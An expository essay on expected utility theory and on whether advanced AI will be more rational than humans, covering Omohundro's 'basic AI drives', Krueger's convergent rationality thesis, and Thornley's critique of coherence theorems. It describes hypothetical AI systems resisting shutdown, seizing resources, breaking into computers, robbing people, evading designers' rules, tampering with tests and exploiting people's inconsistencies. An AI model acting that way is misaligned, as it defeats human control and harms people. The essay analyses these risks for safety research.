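# Ideal rationality and artificial minds: whether machines will be more rational than humans, and whether that endangers us

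## What a rational agent is, and three uses of the idea

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what their actions will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theory centres on an imaginary, ideally rational agent, which always takes the action with the best average result by its own standards, holds beliefs that obey the laws of probability, and never runs short of time or memory while working out what to do. Economists have long used this idea to model shoppers and investors, and philosophers have used it as a standard for good decisions. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use it to describe what very capable machines will be like. Part of the case for fearing such machines rests on the claim that they will come closer to this ideal than humans, who fall well short of it.

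A theorist's account of what a perfectly rational agent would do could be a description of minds, advice to them, or a forecast about machines. The mathematics looks the same in each case, so it is easy to move from one use to another without noticing.

### Expected utility

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A *subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the agent is that something is, or will be, the case. To get the *expected utility* of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

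$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ ranges over the ways the world might turn out, $P(s)$ is the agent's probability for $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of the outcome if the agent does $a$ and the world turns out as $s$. Expected utility is the average of these utilities weighted by their probabilities, and the ideally rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

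A woman is deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a walk. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a version of this example; the numbers here are illustrative.) Without the umbrella, a dry walk is worth 10 to her and a soaking is worth 0. With it, a dry walk is worth 8, since she carries it for nothing, and a wet walk is worth 6. She puts the chance of rain at 30%.

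- Leaving the umbrella: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0
- Taking the umbrella: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4

She should take it. If she thought the chance of rain was only 20%, the sums would be 8.0 for leaving it at home and 7.6 for taking it, so she should leave it. The two options tie at exactly 25%. Being rational doesn't require her to have particular preferences. A walker who enjoys getting wet would assign different values to the outcomes and could be just as rational in going without.

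A rational agent averages utilities rather than money because averaging money gives bad answers. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* traces the averaging of money to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about gambling, in which Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout. Suppose a lottery pays \$1 with probability 1/2, \$2 with probability 1/4, \$4 with probability 1/8, and so on for ever. Each possible prize adds fifty cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give much for a ticket. It is also unwise to stake your last dollar on an even chance of two if losing means going hungry. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead. Each extra dollar brings less satisfaction than the one before, and the lottery is then worth only a finite amount.

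Bernoulli gave everyone the same utility function, the logarithm of their total wealth. Later theorists let it vary from person to person, because people want different things, many of which are not money. This makes it unclear how to assign the numbers, since few people can tell by introspection that a dry walk is worth 8 to them.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to derive utilities from preferences. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not mind which she gets. If the ticket then gives her a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up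 her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, and 4 if it runs from 1 to 5. Both scales are equally good, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are, so it is meaningless to ask how much utility she has in total, or whether her 0.75 is more than somebody else's.

The trick assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, which a sceptic would question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern closed this gap in 1944. They started with only an agent's preferences between lotteries and set four conditions, or axioms, on those preferences.

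*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Such an agent has an answer to whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, but many thoughtful people would say they cannot compare the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that the axiom was a suitable idealisation of reality.

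*Transitivity* is the rule that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer can break this rule if she compares A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and C and A on looks, because she may then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. The classic objection is that a dealer could charge her a fee to trade from A to B to C and back to A, leaving her with the car she started with (a "money pump").

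*Continuity* requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain. Let A be death, B an ordinary afternoon, and C the same afternoon with an extra \$10. Many people protest that no odds would make them risk their lives for \$10. The usual answer is that they would cross a road to pick up a \$10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of death.

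*Independence* is the hardest to see and causes the most trouble. If B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger gamble, and leaving everything else alone, never makes the gamble worse. Put another way, when two gambles agree about what happens in some circumstance, that circumstance should play no part in choosing between them. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous test of it in the early 1950s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one ticket out of a hundred:

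| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$0 |
| Gamble 4 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 1, because Gamble 2 is a sure thing, and also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, because neither is sure and \$2,500 is more than \$2,400. But if we ignore the last column, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4, so by Independence a person who takes 2 over 1 should take 4 over 3. No utility function fits both preferences either. If \$0 has a utility of 0, preferring Gamble 2 to Gamble 1 requires 0.34 × u(\$2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(\$2,500), while preferring Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 requires it to be smaller.

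What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, a lottery $L$ gives each outcome $\omega$ a probability $L(\omega)$, and the agent finds $L$ at least as good as another lottery $M$ exactly when

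$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\;\geq\;\sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

Mathematicians call a result of this kind a representation theorem. Preferences that fit the axioms are *coherent* in the sense relevant to the debate about machines.

This theorem assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are given, but for events like the weather they are not. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a companion theorem with a longer list of axioms. If an agent's preferences among actions satisfy these axioms, they determine a whole set of probabilities as well as a utility function. For example, if you would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely.

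### "As if"

These theorems show only that an observer can describe a rational agent's preferences *as if* the agent were maximising expected utility. They are not evidence that the agent contains a table of utilities and a mechanism that multiplies them by probabilities.

Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, shows this by comparing Bernoulli's version of expected utility theory with von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Bernoulli's version, if taken literally as psychology, describes a procedure. For each option, the decision maker assigns a utility to every outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. She then takes the option with the largest total. In the later version, she ranks the lotteries and takes the one at the top. A theorist afterwards constructs the utility function from her ranking, so it has no part in her decision.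 Economists have mostly been relaxed about whether people do Bernoulli's calculation. Milton Friedman and Savage wrote in 1948 that, in certain decisions, "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and they denied that the theory's validity depended on anyone doing so.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the website Arbital, gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. He accepts every proposal that costs less than \$500,000 per life saved and rejects every one that costs more than \$600,000, and nobody brings him a proposal in between. An onlooker could equally well describe him as pricing a life at \$510,000 or at \$590,000. Robert may find the idea of pricing a life repugnant and never think of a figure. Perhaps he just moves money around until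 he cannot see how to save anyone else.

Some philosophers think utility is psychologically real, something like strength of desire, while others treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. Buchak describes both positions, and the theorems are compatible with either. A machine can likewise be an expected utility maximiser, in the theorems' sense, whether or not any part of it stores utilities or calculates expected utility.

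### Describing, advising, forecasting

The theorems also establish only that if preferences fit the axioms, then the representation exists. Whether anyone's preferences do fit the axioms, should fit them, or will fit them are separate questions, and each of the three uses of the ideal agent concerns a different one.

The *descriptive* use takes the ideal agent as a model of how existing minds behave. Experiments can refute it, and by the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most specialists no longer think expected utility theory an adequate description of human choice, though it keeps wide support as a standard for choosing well. That standard is the *prescriptive* use: how a mind should decide, or how an engineer should build a machine. Philosophers usually say "normative". (Buchak lists another use, which she calls interpretive, where one works backwards from what people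 do to what they believe and want.)

The *predictive* use is most particular to the debate about AI. It treats the ideal agent as a forecast of what advanced machines will become, whoever builds them and whatever their builders intend. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes both the prescriptive and the predictive claim, offering expected utility as the default answer to how one should check one's own decisions and to how a sufficiently advanced machine would look to humans. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, makes the milder claim that AI systems may resemble *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational figure of economics textbooks, more closely than humans do.

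A forecast needs a reason to think that machines will end up satisfying the axioms, and the theorems do not supply one. Levine gives two. First, agents with circular preferences lose out in trade, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Second, developers train AI agents largely by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, so they write an explicit objective into the process. Neither reason is conclusive. Levine warns that an agent trained to earn a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, and he counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the whole picture. Both reasons are claims about competition and training that the 1944 proof does not support, so they need their own arguments.

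Allais's gambles show that we can infer little about how well the theory serves one use from how well it serves another. At a Paris symposium in 1952, Allais put choices of this kind to Leonard Savage, a leading defender of the theory, and Savage's answers broke its axioms. The theory had failed to describe his choices, but he kept it as a norm. On reflection, he decided that his answers were mistakes, comparable to holding two contradictory beliefs, and he changed them.

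Allais drew the opposite conclusion. He held that if we have independent grounds to consider people rational, their choices are evidence about what rationality requires, so widespread violations of Independence count against it. If he was right, description and advice are less separate than Savage supposed. But even Allais could not rely on people's choices alone, since he also needed the premise that they were choosing rationally.

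Even if Savage was right about Independence, it would be rash to predict that other people will follow him. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon put a range of such problems to experienced business executives and gave them arguments for and against the principles they had violated. They tended to correct their circular preferences. They were much less likely to change the Allais-style choices that violated Independence, and a later study found the same.

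We can't predict how a future machine would choose among the four gambles from Savage's change of heart or the executives' stubbornness. Its choices will depend on how its developers trained it and which rivals it had to outcompete. It might satisfy Independence even if Allais was right that rationality doesn't require it, or violate the axiom even if Savage was right that it does. And if the machine did choose coherently, that wouldn't show that building it was wise.

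## The argument that machines will be more rational than humans

The classic argument for this forecast comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who founded a company called Self-Aware Systems. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* records his presentation of it at a conference in San Francisco in September 2007. He discussed *self-improving* AI, meaning a system that understands its own workings and can change them to do better. Omohundro argued that self-improvement would push every such system towards the rational agent of economics. We could therefore predict a good deal of its behaviour, even though someone who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's.

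He made the case again in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and in a book chapter, *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012). The combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently advanced system with goals will try to improve itself, because an improvement helps it towards those goals for the rest of its existence.
2. A system that departs from expected utility maximisation is liable to waste resources, with nothing to show for it by its own standards.
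3. Evolution removes such flaws only where an animal's surroundings or competitors exploit them, so humans still have many.
4. A self-improving system can look for its flaws before they cost it anything, and has a reason to repair them if the repair is cheap enough.
5. Therefore self-improving systems, whatever their starting design, converge on rational economic behaviour and come closer to it than humans do.
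6. For almost any goal, a rational system does better if it protects itself and gets hold of more resources.
7. Therefore a system with a harmless-looking goal will do harmful things unless its designers take care to prevent them.

### Repairing flaws before they cost anything

The first premise covers more systems than it seems to. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, Omohundro counts as intelligent anything that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Such a system would benefit from a faster algorithm for as long as it runs, so few other actions are worth as much to it. He thought it hopeless to try to stop a system from improving itself, and his 2008 paper compares self-improvement to water finding its way downhill. If programmers blocked the system's access to its own code, it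 would treat the block as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion at altering itself, it might build a second program to do the altered computations.

Words like "want" and "try" are shorthand here. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the first premise but uses the same words, and explains that the reasoning does not depend on whether machines really have these mental states. A capable system that pursues an objective will act as if it had them.

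Omohundro also used the theorems differently. Von Neumann and Morgenstern ask the reader to accept a list of axioms, but he conceded that a machine with a complicated history might not obey any particular list. He thought it was a much stronger argument that a machine that broke the axioms would waste resources. Anything a system does, whether calculating or moving, takes some space, time, matter or *free energy* (energy in a form that can do useful work). He called anything that uses these up with no benefit by the system's own standards a *vulnerability*.

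Circular preferences are one example. They waste resources even without a dealer to exploit them, because someone who always prefers the next of three cities will burn petrol driving round in circles. Other vulnerabilities involve chance. Suppose a gambler thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning and also a 60% chance of not winning. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if the horse wins, and 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if the horse doesn't. A bookmaker can sell him both for \$1.20 and pay out \$1 whatever happens. Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities of these kinds must behave as an expected utility maximiser. The theorem assumes completeness, which he thought reasonable because the agent may one day have to choose between any two outcomes.

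To show why animals keep their vulnerabilities, he described a male bird he had once watched. It saw its reflection in a shiny car bumper, apparently took it for a rival, and flew at it. The reflection flew back, and the bird kept attacking for hours and returned every day for a month. This won it no territory or offspring. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have outbred males that attacked them, and the habit would have died out. But there had been no bumpers, and evolution does not remove vulnerabilities before they do harm.

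Omohundro thought the same was true of people. He held that we are quite rational in situations that arose often in our evolutionary past, but make systematic mistakes in new ones unless we have special training. Markets share this limitation because a swindler who profits from someone's inconsistent bets gives the victim a reason to change, while a mistake can last indefinitely if nobody has yet profited from it.

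A self-improving system can inspect its own design, work out which situations would expose a weakness, and repair the weakness before it meets any of them. Omohundro's 2012 chapter extends this to any irrationality that somebody might conceivably exploit in future. It also describes rational behaviour as an attractor for minds that improve themselves, meaning that they would end up rational whether they started out as neural networks or theorem provers.

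Part of the repair would be for the system to write its goals down, since programmers may leave them implicit in a complicated algorithm. Once the system foresees that its later versions will also make changes, it has a reason to state its present goals clearly, so that those versions keep to them. Giving every outcome a number, as a utility function does, also rules out circular preferences. If A's number is larger than B's, and B's is larger than C's, then C's can't be larger than A's. So Omohundro expected advanced machines to contain an explicit utility function, not just to behave as if they had one.

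Against this background, he remarked in more than one talk that the name *homo economicus* is ironic, because the figure describes humans so badly that behavioural economics grew up as a field to study what people do instead. He expected it to describe AIs much better, because humans have only the corrections to their irrational behaviour that past environments forced on their ancestors, and they have little power to redesign themselves. His argument did not depend on machines being unemotional. He accepted that computational limits would usually keep real machines short of the ideal too, and claimed only that they would get closer than humans.

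### The chess robot

The argument so far does not imply that a rational machine would be dangerous. To show how it could be, Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents. Its designers gave it no instinct for self-preservation and no interest in money. But it always chooses the action it expects will win it the most such games.

If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it blocks the attempt. If they keep trying, it eventually looks for a way to stop them permanently. It also resists being made to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. It breaks into other computers when it learns that they could help it analyse positions, and it robs people at cash machines when it learns that money buys chess books and computing time. Omohundro compared it to a human sociopath fixated on chess, although it bears nobody any malice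 and just has no goal that would count against doing these things.

Adding rules might not stop the robot from robbing people. If its designers made its utility drop sharply whenever it came within ten feet of a cash machine, it might rob people eleven feet away. If they forbade it to take things by force, it might hire someone else to do so. Omohundro's point was that people can describe what they want from a machine much more easily than they can list everything they don't want.

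The argument applies beyond chess, because almost any goal takes some matter, energy, space or time. Omohundro described rational systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility. What he called the *efficiency* drive is the drive to get more utility from the same resources. It would lead a system to speed up its algorithms, compress its memories, and shift resources between its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in each. A second drive, *self-preservation*, includes protecting the system's utility function. An agent that loves books would fail by its present standards if it let an arsonist turn it into an agent that burns them.

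Omohundro thought the drive to *acquisition* was the source of most of the frightening scenarios, such as a chess machine trying to build a spaceship because most of the universe's resources are in space. The last drive is *creativity*, finding new ways to turn resources into utility, and he thought that music, love and poetry could arise from it. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains that he calls these subgoals drives because they appear in so many kinds of systems. Designers can counteract them, but a system that doesn't follow them will usually achieve less.

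If all self-improving systems approach expected utility maximisation, the chess robot is a warning about such systems in general, not just about one badly designed machine. We can then predict what any of them will do by asking which action would most increase its expected utility. But Omohundro thought the drives would appear almost as strongly in systems with limited reasoning, and gave the example of insects that expertly avoid predators. His account therefore leaves open how much of the danger comes from rationality. His argument that rationality produces these drives was also informal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, called such arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and offered a mathematical model of them.

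### Exploiting people, and advising them

A more rational machine could also harm people by exploiting their irrationality, even if it never resisted being switched off or broke into anything. Omohundro told an audience in Memphis that adversaries have an incentive to seek out your irrationalities and take money from you. He offered this as an explanation of how markets make agents more rational, but if machines become more consistent while people stay as they are, people will bear the losses.

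A car dealer who hopes to profit from a customer's circular preferences has to come across such a customer by luck. A sales program that talks to millions of people could test each of them for inconsistencies, then choose which features of a car to mention and in what order. The goal of selling more cars might be enough to make it do this, even if its owners never meant it to cheat. The program could succeed without being perfectly rational, as long as it was more consistent than its customers, or at least better at spotting their inconsistencies.

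This forecast is also a reason to look forward to such machines. Vulnerabilities cause a mind to lose things it cares about, so a mind with fewer of them gets more of those things, and people care about many good things. A hospital administrator less consistent than Robert might, without noticing, pay for one treatment at \$700,000 per life saved while refusing another at \$400,000. An adviser that caught the discrepancy could help the administrator save more patients with the same budget.

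Omohundro expected autonomous systems to improve medicine, make finance more stable and take over much of human drudgery. He pointed out that an altruistic machine would put its resources into world peace as single-mindedly as the robot puts them into chess. He found some comfort even in self-interest, because fighting wastes both sides' resources, which gives rational agents that can't overpower each other a reason to make peace. Whether we should hope for more rational machines or fear them would then depend on what their utility functions reward. He regarded the choice of utility function as the only real way people could influence a system that can change everything else about itself.

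### Whether every system would start to converge

Omohundro's systems already have goals, choose actions for their consequences and can examine themselves. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2019) asked about systems without these traits. He described the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable, whatever their starting design, and named it the *convergent rationality thesis*. He warned that his account was "hand-wavy", but suspected that many disagreements about AI risk depended on whether people believed the thesis.

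Krueger's main example is a program that learns from labelled examples, say to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Some pictures are too blurred for anyone to classify, so the program can't score 100% through better predictions alone. It could do so by tampering with the test so that every picture shows a cat. An agent that valued accuracy and weighed consequences would do this if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't, even when they have the chance. When a reader asked for a case, he cited his own unpublished work and a similar experiment in a paper he co-wrote. If the strong form of the thesis is right, such a program would begin to cheat given enough capacity and enough pressure to score well.

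Krueger suspected that this is wrong, and explained why with an analogy from mathematics. If you start with a whole number and keep adding one, the numbers keep growing but never reach infinity. Mathematicians call the first number after all the whole numbers ω, and you can go on from there to ω + 1, but you have to start at ω. In the same way, a fairly rational system might see what it would gain by becoming more rational, while a system that starts below some threshold keeps improving and never crosses it.

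Krueger saw considerations on both sides. Engineers seem free to decide how rational a system is, since they can give it goals that cover only the next few moments or build a mistake into its model of the world. If that works, they could control very capable machines by leaving them irrational in chosen ways. But systems sometimes get around such limits. OpenAI had trained a simulated robot whose controller had no memory, and its researchers believed the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. Krueger also thought it broadly right that the simplest solution to a hard enough task may contain a goal-seeking process that nobody put there on purpose. Random changes and competition between systems might also carry some of them over a threshold that they would never cross through deliberate self-improvement.

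A commenter called dxu defended the thesis with the example of an agent that is perfectly rational except that its builders have made it certain that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. No evidence can change this belief. But when the agent designs a successor, it doesn't build the belief in, because it assumes that any competent reasoner will discover that 51 is prime. The successor does the arithmetic and avoids the error, which the first agent never noticed. dxu admitted that this agent, like the others in the same comment, was almost fully rational to begin with, and that minds as messy as ours might not follow the same path. So the example shows how the last stage of convergence might happen, but it doesn't address Krueger's doubt about how convergence starts.

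Some flaws might survive even in a very capable agent. Another commenter imagined an agent that cares only about the next hour and builds a helper that cares only about the first hour after the helper's own creation. Aeons later, the helper may have taken over the universe and still be devoting everything to that one hour, through time travel if possible. Krueger agreed that self-improvement would remove some kinds of irrationality and leave others, and said this was the point of his analogy.

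Steve, a third commenter, doubted that there was a general pull towards rationality. He pictured the possible sets of goals and inclinations as a flat plain with some dangerous patches. A system that drifted might wander into one, but nothing would draw it in. He expected rational machines anyway, because people want things like a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and the most effective way to achieve a goal is usually to build an agent that pursues it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed, but added that people can also build systems to which the thesis doesn't apply, such as Google Maps. Krueger thought these incentives were a larger source of risk than convergence, but he wanted to keep the two separate because his thesis is about systems that become more rational without anyone asking them to.

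One reader argued that a safety plan that relies on the thesis being false needs quite strong arguments even if the thesis has only a 1% chance of being true, so we needn't decide whether it is more likely true than false. Krueger replied that he would rather reduce the risk as fast as possible than insist on solutions that deserve high confidence.

The research group AI Impacts later reached a conclusion close to Krueger's. Its *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) denies that the theorems force advanced AI to be coherent, but argues that they imply some pressure towards coherence on a system that is at least minimally goal-directed. The group's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes how this pressure could affect an actual machine. The machine may reform its own preferences, its designers or training may remove the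 inconsistencies, or coherent machines may have an advantage over others. Omohundro relies mostly on the machine reforming itself, and Krueger's threshold is mainly a problem for that route. Designers and competition could make a system more coherent even if it never examined itself.

### Yudkowsky's weaker claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more cautious forecast that doesn't require self-improvement. He uses *optimisation* to mean any search for better behaviour, whether by the agent or by its programmers. An agent that keeps paying for circular taxi rides may notice the waste and change, and if it doesn't, its programmers may notice and change it.

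Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* summarises the claim. If humans can predict an inconsistency, it must be fairly easy to find, and a strong and general enough process of optimisation should already have found and removed it. We should therefore not expect to predict any particular way in which a highly optimised agent will contradict itself. Similarly, a beginner can be sure that a chess master will make some mistakes over a long career, but can't say that her next move will be one of them.

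This claim is about how the agent looks to us, and the agent may have flaws we cannot see. Yudkowsky also allowed that someone might get a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms on a huge amount of computing power while preventing it from improving itself, and that such a system might still be incoherent in predictable ways. He put the chance that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation at 75%.

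### The premises that need evidence

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, chose Omohundro's paper as one of five predictions to analyse. As *AI prediction case study 5* notes, the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will become rational. To get from the theorem to a danger, the argument needs several further claims:

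- Advanced systems will try to improve themselves, or their developers and rivals will put equivalent pressure on them.
- An agent that breaks the axioms really does end up worse off by its own standards, and can avoid this only by obeying them.
- A machine can find and repair its inconsistencies at a price worth paying, given how much computing this takes.
- Evolution left humans with inconsistencies that a machine would lack.
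- The systems that developers actually build become more consistent as they become more capable, instead of stalling below a threshold.
- A machine has to come close to ideal rationality, or at least closer than humans do, before its goals make it dangerous.

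## What the mathematical proofs about consistent choice show

The simplest argument for Omohundro's claim that breaking the axioms wastes resources is the money pump.

### Three cents a round

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny each time to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. Each round leaves it with A again and three cents poorer, so after ten rounds it has lost thirty cents.

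The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy was never worse and sometimes better. It could have kept both A and its money. We can see that this was a mistake without judging what A, B and C are really worth.

A more far-sighted agent would escape this particular pump. If it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one, it can reason backwards. If it ever held B, it would pay to get A, so accepting B means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it should stop once it has C. It ends up paying one penny to swap A for C, which it prefers to keeping A.

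For this reason, philosophers usually require a money pump to produce a loss even when the agent knows every trade it will be offered, because otherwise we could blame the loss on ignorance. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) constructs pumps meant to meet this requirement.

### Yudkowsky's coherence argument

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky treats the money pump as one case of a much more general pattern, found in a large family of "coherence theorems". In each theorem, if an agent isn't defeating itself in some particular way, we can view it as consistent in a corresponding way. He thinks the whole family points to expected utility.

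One of his examples involves no money. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three apples. She now has five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, which is a waste if she likes apples at all. No exchange rate between apples and oranges makes sense of her trades, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three.

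In another example, Allais-style preferences lead to a loss. A woman would rather have \$1 million for certain than a 90% chance of \$5 million. But she would also rather have a 45% chance of \$5 million than a 50% chance of \$1 million. Yudkowsky puts a switch in front of her, set to A, and tells her he will toss a coin in a minute. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets \$1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of \$5 million with the switch at B.

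Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of \$1 million and B a 45% chance of \$5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now A offers a certain \$1 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin had landed heads, she would have spent one cent and won nothing. Either way, she would have done better to leave the switch alone.

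We can set out the argument that people draw from such cases as follows:

1. If we cannot represent an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced machines will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced machines as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky's own conclusion is only about how such a machine would look to humans, and he didn't claim to have proved the first premise. In a footnote to the essay, he calls its demonstrations "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". For an actual theorem, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he says he doesn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration.

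### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite and argued that none of them establishes the first premise.

- *Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem*, like Savage's, links the axioms to the existence of a utility function. Neither has anything to do with dominated strategies or losing money.
- *Dutch book arguments*, like the one about Omohundro's gambler, do concern guaranteed losses. But they constrain only beliefs, so the agent's preferences could still be in any sort of disorder.
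- *Cox's theorem* gives conditions under which degrees of belief behave like probabilities, and again leaves preferences alone.
- *Wald's complete class theorem* comes closest. It considers policies, which assign an action to each thing the agent might observe. No other policy dominates a given policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a chance. But the theorem starts from an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

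The most serious gap is the assumption of completeness. An expected utility maximiser must have complete preferences, because any two utilities are either equal or one is greater. So an argument that assumes completeness assumes much of what it was supposed to prove.

Omohundro had defended the assumption by arguing that an agent may one day have to choose between any two outcomes. Thornley answers that an agent can choose without either having a preference or being indifferent. If someone is indifferent between two pots of \$10, she will take whichever pot we add a dollar to. But if she can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the matter. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*. If we made her choose, she would pick the egg or the album, but that wouldn't show that she valued them exactly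 equally.

### The egg and the album

Completeness would have a justification if agents with preferential gaps were bound to lose money. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this kind in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. Here A is the egg, B is the album, and A-minus is the egg less a penny. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either.

The agent starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for B, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers to swap B for A-minus, and the agent may accept again, since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. The agent now has the same egg but one penny less, a loss it could have foreseen.

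But nothing in the agent's preferences made it accept both offers. The agent with circular preferences wanted each swap, whereas this one could have refused either without giving up anything it preferred. Thornley proposes a rule that would keep it safe: the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. It can still swap the egg (A) for the album, but it must then refuse A-minus, which is worse than the egg, so it keeps the album. It has lost nothing, because it doesn't consider the album worse than the egg.

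The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Thornley's proof requires these conditions, but it doesn't require that the agent can rank everything. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. The rule would force it to act against its preferences only by forbidding X, because X is worse than A, and leaving just Y, which is worse than X. But then Y would be worse than A too, so the agent would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A and kept A.

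The rule does require the agent to remember what it has turned down. Whether it will swap the album for A-minus depends on whether it once turned down the egg, so we can't predict its choice just from what it now has. This is a drawback in designing such an agent, though it seems a minor one for a computer.

Rohin Shah, who also took part in the discussion of Krueger's thesis, replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Every theorem has assumptions, and Shah offered a short one of his own. Let $p(x,y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation $x$ to situation $y$, and suppose that no closed loop of moves gets a positive total payment out of it. Then

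$$p(x,y)>0 \ \text{ and } \ p(y,z)>0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(z,x)<0.$$

If $p(z,x)$ were zero or more, the loop from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$ would bring in money. In the penny example, each of the three payments is one cent, so the loop brings in three cents.

Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences, which is much weaker than requiring agents to maximize expected utility. Shah himself had noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the function $p$ gives a price for every possible move. The transitivity axiom also covers options an agent finds merely *at least as good*, and Gustafsson thinks a money pump for this version needs completeness. His money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so rejecting it would also weaken the arguments for those axioms.

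By the end the two agreed about nearly everything except whether earlier writers had made an error. Shah thought that nobody should expect a description of a theorem in ordinary English to list every assumption. That is reasonable in general, but a writer should mention the assumptions that readers might dispute, such as completeness.

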